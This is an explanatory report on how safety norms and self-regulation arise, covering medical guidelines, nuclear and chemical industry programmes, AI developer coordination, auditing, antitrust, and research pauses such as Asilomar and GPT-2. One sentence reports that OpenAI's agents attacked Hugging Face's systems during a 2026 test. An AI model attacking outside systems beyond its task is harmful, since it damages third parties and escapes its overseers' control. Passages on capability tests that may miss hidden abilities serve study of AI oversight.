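In 2013 Darrel Francis and colleagues at Imperial College London combined the nine trials that remained after they excluded DECREASE. There were 162 deaths among 5,264 patients on beta-blockers and 129 among 5,265 on placebo, an increase of 27% (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%) (NEJM, 2013). POISE supplied most of the patients, so this was not much of an independent check on it. The other eight trials had 33 deaths among 1,090 patients on beta-blockers and 32 among 1,088 on placebo, which is almost no difference. The combined result is weak evidence that the drugs killed people, but a class I recommendation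 requires evidence or general agreement that a treatment helps, and the reliable trials showed no sign that beta-blockers saved lives.

The European recommendation nevertheless stayed at class I until 31 July 2014 (Cole and Francis, 2014, *Perioperative β blockade*), six years after POISE and more than two and a half years after Erasmus announced its findings. Cole and Francis wanted guideline committees to be able to make urgent changes without waiting for a full revision. The new American guideline came out a day after the European change and weakened the advice on high-risk patients from class IIa to class IIb, Physician's Weekly reported.

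The number of deaths caused by the delay is very uncertain. Francis's group estimated that abandoning the European guideline would prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK, according to MDedge. Cole and Francis later put the European total at 800,000, but the *European Heart Journal* withdrew their article within 48 hours for further review, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Any such estimate depends on how many doctors followed the guideline and on the estimated 27% increase in mortality. If the true increase was close to 1%, very few patients died as a result.

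### When is it wise to act early?

The harm that beta-blockers and monitoring could each do if they turned out to be a mistake mattered more than the type of evidence behind them. The usual ranking of evidence puts randomised trials at the top, and by that ranking doctors should have trusted beta-blockers more. But a beta-blocker given to the wrong patient can cause a stroke, while a useless monitor wastes money and attention. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of alarms led to no change in treatment.

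Suppose a practice takes 1 unit of money and effort a year and provides 10 units of benefit a year if it works. Let p be the chance that it works, and H the yearly harm, in the same units, if it does not. Adopting it is worthwhile on average when 10p − (1 − p)H is more than 1. This requires p to be above 10% if H is zero, and above 55% if H is 10.

A profession can also test the practice. Suppose p is 50%, a three-year trial would settle the matter, and the profession would otherwise keep the practice for 20 years. The average total value of each choice is then as follows.

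| | No harm if mistaken (H = 0) | Harm if mistaken (H = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and never test | 80 | −20 |
| Wait for the trial, adopt if it succeeds | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Adopt now, run the trial, drop the practice if it fails | 88.5 | 73.5 |

Adopting the practice without a test is slightly better than waiting for one if a mistake would do no harm. If a mistake would do harm, starting early makes little difference as long as somebody runs the trial, but skipping the trial is far worse. The bottom row also assumes that doctors stop the practice as soon as the trial fails. If they take another six years, as the European guideline did after POISE, the figure of 73.5 falls to 40.5.

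A firm norm can make it impossible to run the trial that would test it. POISE excluded any patient whose doctor already planned to give a beta-blocker. If every doctor had followed the official advice, the researchers would have had nobody to recruit. When a profession agrees on a practice too early, doctors who doubt it begin to look careless, particularly once hospitals' quality scores depend on it, and fewer patients go without it for comparison. The profession can reduce this risk by encouraging a practice before requiring it, or by having hospitals adopt it on different dates chosen at random.

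Demanding strong evidence for everything can also keep useful standards from being adopted. Eichhorn thinks the anaesthetists' society is unlikely ever to write another detailed standard of care, partly because of the legal consequences. The society now subjects its advice to exhaustive literature searches and statistical review, which the 1986 standards might well have failed.

Many AI safety criteria rest on immature measurements. A low score on a test for help with weapons may mean that a model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out. Running the test before release takes time and money but does little direct harm if it turns out to be uninformative, so developers can reasonably expect it of one another now. Treating a low score as sufficient grounds for release requires much better evidence, because a developer that trusts a faulty test may leave out safeguards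 it would otherwise have kept. Developers can collect that evidence only if they keep checking the scores against what models do after release and keep trying rival tests on the same models. If they all run only one test, they will find it much harder to discover what it misses.

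## How do competitors come to hold one another to safety standards?

A serious accident at a nuclear reactor or chemical plant may hurt even the careful companies in the industry, whereas an anaesthetist who stops watching a patient endangers that patient and perhaps raises one hospital's insurance premiums. Nuclear and chemical companies therefore have a reason to care how safely their competitors work, and in the 1980s both industries set up programmes in the United States to act on it. Nuclear companies began inspecting one another's plants. Chemical companies promised to follow a shared code, but for years nobody from outside checked whether they did.

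### Nuclear companies inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and imposed new rules on existing ones. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another accident at any company's reactor could have turned the public against all the companies.

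Reactor owners also shared the financial risk of accidents. If the damage from an accident exceeded the plant's own insurance, federal law required every reactor owner to contribute up to $5 million per reactor at first, and up to $63 million from 1988.

Owners who would all lose money from an accident at one plant will not necessarily inspect one another's plants. Suppose there are 50 owners, an accident at one plant would cost the other 49 owners $10 million each, and inspections would cut that plant's yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. The inspections would be worth $100,000 a year to each of the others, or $4.9 million in total. If they cost $1 million a year, no single owner would pay for them, but all 49 would gain by sharing the cost. INPO gave the companies a way to share that cost.

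A team of about 20 people from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), including staff from other companies' plants, typically spends two weeks at a plant roughly every two years. They watch operators at work, question managers and examine maintenance. The team reports its findings to the company's chief executive. The company writes a plan to address them, and the next team checks whether it followed the plan. INPO also rates each plant overall from 1, the best, to 5. The visitors take home ideas for their own plants.

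INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public, partly so that staff will talk openly about mistakes. But Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives each named company's score. An executive with a poor score had to sit among the people whose opinion probably mattered most to him, and they all knew his plant might cost them money. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums.

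### What happened at Peach Bottom?

Rees treats the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as the major test of INPO's power. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its leaders had repeatedly pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change how it managed the plant, but the company did too little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

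INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plan. In a January 1988 letter, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that the plan would not work unless the company changed its whole approach to running nuclear plants. The letter became public, and the company's president and chairman soon left. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

Philadelphia Electric's leaders ignored peer pressure for several years. It worked once the NRC had closed the Peach Bottom plant and the company needed to convince people that it had changed. Rees concludes that INPO depended on the regulator behind it. But the NRC had inspected the plant for years too, and a government official might have found it harder than Pate did to tell a company that its top managers were the problem.

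Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, which suggests that plants were running more smoothly. We can't tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every American nuclear company belonged to it, leaving no nonmembers to compare, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant repeatedly while the damage grew.

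### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The Canadian chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care soon afterwards, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Its roughly 180 members had to commit to codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. They reported their own progress to the association, which did not publish individual companies' results.

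For *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies. They used pollution reports that some 3,600 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had filed with the government for the years 1987 to 1996. They weighted each release by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

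Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more for their size and to be better known. King and Lenox argue that members improved no faster because the association had no real penalties, so a company could join, share in the programme's good name and leave the work to others. The pressures to imitate that DiMaggio and Powell describe should have been strong in such a programme, but they were apparently not strong enough to prevent this free-riding.

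The comparison could miss some of the code's benefits. If non-members copied the code, it would have reduced pollution without creating a difference between the groups. The code also covered more than pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69%. Both estimates depend on how well they adjusted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. If both are roughly right, the results may differ because an explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Companies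 may need less policing when they would suffer from their own carelessness.

Responsible Care did seem to protect the chemical industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company used to lower others' share prices, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. So a programme can relieve the pressure that led companies to create it even if it hasn't made them cleaner.

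In the 2000s the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to be certified by outside auditors. Companies may choose a certificate that combines Responsible Care with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), a study of more than 3,000 large American facilities by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, found that those certified under ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than others did. The study tried to account for the possibility that cleaner facilities seek certification, though this is hard to rule out entirely. ISO 14001's auditors do not publish their findings and its penalties are mild, so even fairly weak outside checks may be better than none.

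### What made the difference?

| | Nuclear power in the 1980s | Chemicals in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the programme | A little over 50 | About 180 |
| Could one company's accident hurt the others? | Yes | Yes |
| Did members compete for customers? | Hardly, since most had a local monopoly | Yes |
| Who checked? | Visiting teams that included other companies' staff | Members reported on themselves |
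| What could a careless member lose? | Peers' respect, cheap insurance and, through the NRC, its licence to operate | Very little |

A shared reputation cannot be enough, because the nuclear and chemical industries both had one. Inspection and credible penalties most likely explain INPO's greater power, since King and Lenox attribute the chemical industry's failure mainly to the lack of them.

The two cases cannot show whether a programme needs all of inspection, penalties and a small membership, because INPO had all three and Responsible Care began with none. Many facilities had ISO 14001 certificates, which suggests that a small group helps but may not be essential. The cases also cannot show how much INPO benefited from the lack of competition between its members, which meant that a utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia to run its reactors better. The outcomes differ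 too. Emergency shutdowns interrupt a company's own electricity sales, so nuclear companies might have reduced them even under a weaker programme.

Frontier AI developers are fewer than the nuclear companies were, and they seem to share a reputation to some extent. In 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But the developers compete fiercely for the same customers, so an accident at one may send business to another. Most nuclear companies could not lose business to each other in this way.

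### What the Frontier Model Forum shares and publishes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Under an agreement the Forum announced in 2025, members can tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that might endanger the public. A company that discovers a new way to get weapons advice past a model's safeguards can warn the others before it spreads.

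The Frontier Model Forum also publishes what its members have learned about testing. Its *Issue Brief* drew on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts. It advises testers to consult specialists in each danger and to ask the same question in several ways, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. It also recommends testing the whole product as well as the bare model and, in many cases, measuring how much more help the model gives than a web search would. The brief suggests publishing some test questions and keeping the rest private, so that outsiders can judge the test without future models learning the answers. The Forum has also published a brief on models' written reasoning.

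A later technical report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes three ways of judging whether a model is dangerous. The easiest is to compare it with a model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer may need to go no further. Otherwise, testers can look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think novices need to make a weapon but lack. They might check, for example, whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. If it can, they can have novices attempt a harmless imitation of the whole task, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

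A new developer could learn a lot from this, but the Forum presents the report as a view of the whole field and accepts that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously connects evidence to conclusions. The Forum's reports are public, but they don't show which members use which method or how well, so readers can't tell from them which members are careless. INPO kept its findings from the public but showed each chief executive where the others stood.

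### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful AI models before release. He wanted the federal government to oversee the body and the industry to provide most of its money, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases immediately, like the one that regulates aviation.

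The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after the essay. By 24 September the companies had dropped government oversight from the plan and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

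The fullest account of the Authority's tasks is 李's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's reporting. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out what developers must do to keep promises they have already made. It would also decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The planners had not settled whether it should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had the resources to keep up.

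Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, although the companies had not approached everyone on their lists. Appointing Barnes and Christiano would add to the overlap between companies, evaluators and government.

Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that federal oversight fell away because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a public-private regulator, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

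FINRA's power comes from the government, so the Authority would lack that source of power without government backing. American law requires nearly every stockbroker who deals with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules. A stockbroker who dislikes FINRA's standards therefore cannot simply leave and carry on trading, but an AI developer could presumably leave the Authority and stay in business. Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly released models were not expected to face its first assessments, although they might later if their models became capable enough.

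### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Under the accord, a developer should have controls on dangerous capabilities and on models that hack systems unintentionally. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

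The accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". In Bicchieri's terms, the signing gave each company some reason to think that the others would accept outside audits and that they expected it to do the same.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by early December the companies in the accord had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. As far as public reports show, the Standards Authority was still only a plan. If the companies and the Authority keep to their timetables, the first auditors may start work before the Authority has decided what qualifications auditors need.

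### Can AI companies police themselves?

The auditors' independence may matter as much as their qualifications. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells such audits and would gain from stricter accreditation, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the concern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes how factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but when the researchers had the measurements repeated, 59% did. For other factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories cut pollution. AI developers could adopt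 the same safeguards without any new law, but they would have to give up choosing their own auditor.

Amodei proposed that each developer give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the developer kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this in September regardless of what its rivals did, and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also argues that the industry's moral concerns conflict with its financial interests, and points out that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay going public.

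The Peach Bottom case supports Karpf's argument about penalties, since years of expert criticism achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. Insurers and large customers could also penalize a developer by turning it away if its auditor had found serious faults. A government could reward membership of a body like the Standards Authority, for example by protecting members from some lawsuits over what users do with their models.

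Other critics worry about who would write the standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant companies choosing them. For example, a standard that requires an expensive team of evaluators might cost Google almost nothing relative to its income and keep a small rival out of the market. Gomez has a commercial interest too, but this is a real danger in any standard that established companies write.

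The companies' best reply is that voluntary practices do spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He writes that almost every time a few recruits have done this, the other companies have become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible where skilled engineers are scarce, but it is the company's own account, and Amodei names no practice that spread this way. The mechanism should also work better for practices that recruits can see, such as a published policy, than for how thoroughly a team tests a model just before a release.

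In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, Stavros Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator controlled by the White House. A president could use such a regulator against a developer he or she dislikes, or could abolish the rules, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI.

Some of the companies want government regulation. Hassabis's original plan included federal oversight, and Amodei now also proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast AI could be used to build more capable AI. So the Standards Authority looks more like a fallback after the federal government declined to act than the arrangement its founders first wanted.

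### Can competitors legally agree to be careful?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A shared method for testing whether a model helps with weapons would usually carry little legal risk, because companies could still compete on price, quality and release dates. An agreement to hold back better models for six months is much riskier, because no competitor would offer customers anything better in the meantime. Amodei accepts that some coordination on pace is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

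Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful. Ten years later it ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The companies behind the vote had argued that plastic was a fire risk. Gomez's complaint about a cartel raises the same suspicion about AI standards.

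On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

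To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies agreed, and several leaders may say similar things because the same events alarmed them. Courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government to act. But the suit shows why any attempt to build a norm among rivals is difficult. Companies can use public statements to reassure one another that they are willing to adopt a practice, but if that practice is slowing down, an antitrust lawyer could present the same statements as evidence of a conspiracy. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators carries less of this risk, because it did not depend on what anyone else promised.

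Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could state which kinds of cooperation the government considers harmless, such as sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, without giving companies general permission to coordinate. The Justice Department already reviews companies' plans on request and tells them whether it currently intends to object.

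But such a letter does not stop private customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. A 2004 law spares standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government. To qualify, a body must let interested parties take part and balance their interests, which would probably mean giving companies such as Cohere a say in the Standards Authority's rules. Even then, the law would protect only the Authority, and its member companies could still owe triple damages.

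## Can researchers agree on what not to do or publish?

Researchers have sometimes tried to agree not to run an experiment or publish a result, whereas most of the norms described so far require people to do something, such as register a trial or watch a patient. Biologists managed this for about two years in the 1970s, and AI researchers partly managed it in 2019. Such agreements are difficult partly because scientists already have a strong norm in favour of publishing.

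### The duty to publish

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) set out four norms that scientists hold one another to. He called one of them "communism", which later writers usually call communalism. Under this norm, findings belong to everyone because scientists build on each other's work, and discoverers can claim only recognition. Secrecy breaks the norm even when nobody profits from it. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left important discoveries unpublished, and Merton quotes Aldous Huxley, who felt that such a man was "selfish and anti-social".

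Scientists also publish out of ambition, since they get recognition only by publishing, and usually by publishing first. A scientist who keeps quiet about a dangerous result can therefore seem bad-mannered and lose the credit to someone else.

Scientists have made such agreements before. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, mentions that in April 1940 physicists outside Germany, Italy and Japan agreed not to publish nuclear physics results that might help those countries build a bomb. Unlike the physicists, the biologists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had no war or common enemy to persuade them.

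### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and microbiologists who heard of the plan worried that the virus's genes might spread. Berg called off the experiment in early 1972. By 1973, researchers in California had found a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, and scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

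The Academy turned to Berg, whose group published its answer in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974. The group asked scientists to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments with genes from animal viruses. Nobody had tried to suspend particular experiments in a new field before, and some of the group felt they were infringing on other scientists' freedom. But scientists observed the pause. Britain's Medical Research Council essentially banned the experiments, and one company enclosed a notice with its enzymes saying it had supplied them on the understanding that buyers would comply.

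In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do about the pause in recombinant DNA experiments. Some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the pause permanent. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution.

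| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
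| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, bacteria that have passed rigorous tests of containment |

The biologist Sydney Brenner came up with the idea of using weakened bacteria, which the participants thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. A few experiments still had to wait, including any that copied toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. For all other experiments, the agreement replaced a request to stop with a procedure. It probably succeeded largely because an ambitious biologist could accept that and still publish.

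### What the funding added

Berg and colleagues could only urge scientists to use the four levels as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that summer, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists".

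NIH was paying for most of the research, so it could make the precautions a condition of funding. On 23 June 1976 it issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar statement and applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The agency said in its announcement (NIH, 1976) that it would send copies to about 25,000 recipients of its funding and ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used.

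These gatekeepers had no power over companies that paid for their own experiments. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require the same precautions of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but this did not cover privately funded research. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. The government used the Food and Drug Administration as a partial substitute for legislation. Peterson writes that the health secretary, Joseph Califano, told the agency to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines.

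Scientists meanwhile learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. The guidelines needed revision within six months, but NIH had included no quick way to change them, so the revision took until January 1979. The new version exempted many experiments and relaxed the containment requirements for others. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first version had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. We can't tell whether the pause prevented any accident. It did show that scientists would stop temporarily, and a rule they could later relax was easier to accept than a permanent ban.

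### Who and what did Asilomar leave out?

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by reminding participants that they would not be discussing biological warfare. Peterson says that fear of such weapons had been easing as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Airlocks and weakened bacteria can prevent an accident, but they do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm.

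The public was also missing from Asilomar. Apart from 16 journalists and 4 lawyers, everyone there was a molecular biologist. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, but he could not come and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested instead. The participants talked about how to do the research safely and hardly discussed whether to do it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI researchers share their work, quotes the historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut's criticism that treating the hazard as a laboratory problem that scientists could solve left no place for ecologists or for the people who might be affected.

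A wider meeting might well have failed to agree on anything. The public also got a say soon afterwards, though many scientists resented it. NIH held open hearings before it issued the guidelines, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required extra precautions after a review board of mostly ordinary citizens examined the research. The omission of weapons was harder to correct, because nobody was responsible for returning to the subject.

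### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In December 2015 another group of scientists tried to limit heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that a child would be born with the change and could pass it on. The organisers of an international summit in Washington, with Baltimore as their chair, declared that it would be irresponsible to use the method to make a baby until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. They said laboratory research on embryos could continue.

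In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to stop a father from passing it on. Several American scientists had known something of his plans but not made them public. Scientists around the world condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

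The condemnation of He Jiankui is good evidence that a norm existed, and his prison sentence may have deterred imitators, but both came after he had edited the embryos.

Commercial interest put a different kind of pressure on the norm in 2025 and 2026. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said in 2025 that they wanted to edit embryos to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and promised to study safety before going further. In May 2025, three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to make babies. Congress also bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of this. But a privately funded company doesn't depend on grants or journals, and it can look for a country with looser rules.

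Biologists have tried to act earlier on mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought nobody could make a mirror bacterium for at least ten years, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it.

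UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary moratorium, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limit should lie, but found it hard to agree. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Even so, this is a good time to seek agreement. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium yet, so few researchers would have to give up work they have nearly finished.

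### Why is it harder to hold back than to follow a procedure?

An agreement not to do a dangerous experiment can fail if just one laboratory breaks it. Suppose 100 laboratories could do the experiment, and each has a 99% chance of holding back this year. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 hold back is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). One defector barely weakens a required procedure, such as filtering the laboratory's air. If each laboratory had a 99% chance of filtering its air, about 99 of them would do it, and the public would get nearly all the benefit.

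A laboratory can defect without being reckless. If each laboratory estimates the danger for itself, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate may be wrong. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Compliance is also hard to check. An inspector can look at an air filter, but nobody can watch every laboratory for an experiment that isn't supposed to happen. Colleagues abroad who knew of He Jiankui's plans could have raised the alarm, but most scientists learned of the twins after their birth.

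An agreement to hold back also becomes more tempting to break when others keep it, whereas in the first publishing game a company had more reason to publish its test results if its rival did too. When scientists agree to leave a discovery alone, those who keep the agreement don't compete with anyone who breaks it, and under Merton's norms whoever publishes first gets the recognition. He Jiankui seems to have expected praise, but he got notoriety and a prison sentence.

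### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

AI researchers have usually put their models online for anyone to download. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but released only the smallest of its four versions. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, OpenAI withheld the others because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and because it wanted researchers to start discussing what they should publish.

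Staff members told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. They expected later models to be much more dangerous and thought that by then it would be too late to change researchers' habits. They also said they had noticed that Google was working on similar models and wanted to act before Google released one.

OpenAI planned to release larger versions over time and watch how people used each one, an approach it called staged release. The first version had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the second, released that spring, had 355 million, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The third came out in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

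The plan depended on what everyone else who could build such a model chose to do. The methods were already public, and Shevlane estimates that the computing cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Four groups tested the plan.

- In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model that they had trained to write fake news. They kept the largest versions off the internet but gave them to researchers who asked by email.
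- In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, said that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would release it. OpenAI's staff told him about the risks but did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, by arguing that the model mattered less than the precedent. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break a norm of caution, so he kept it back. His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original.
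- In August, two graduate students at Brown University released a model of about the same quality as the largest GPT-2.
- In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one, arguing among other things that scientists' own moratoriums were inadequate.

Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing power to make these copies, because it wanted researchers to use its chips.

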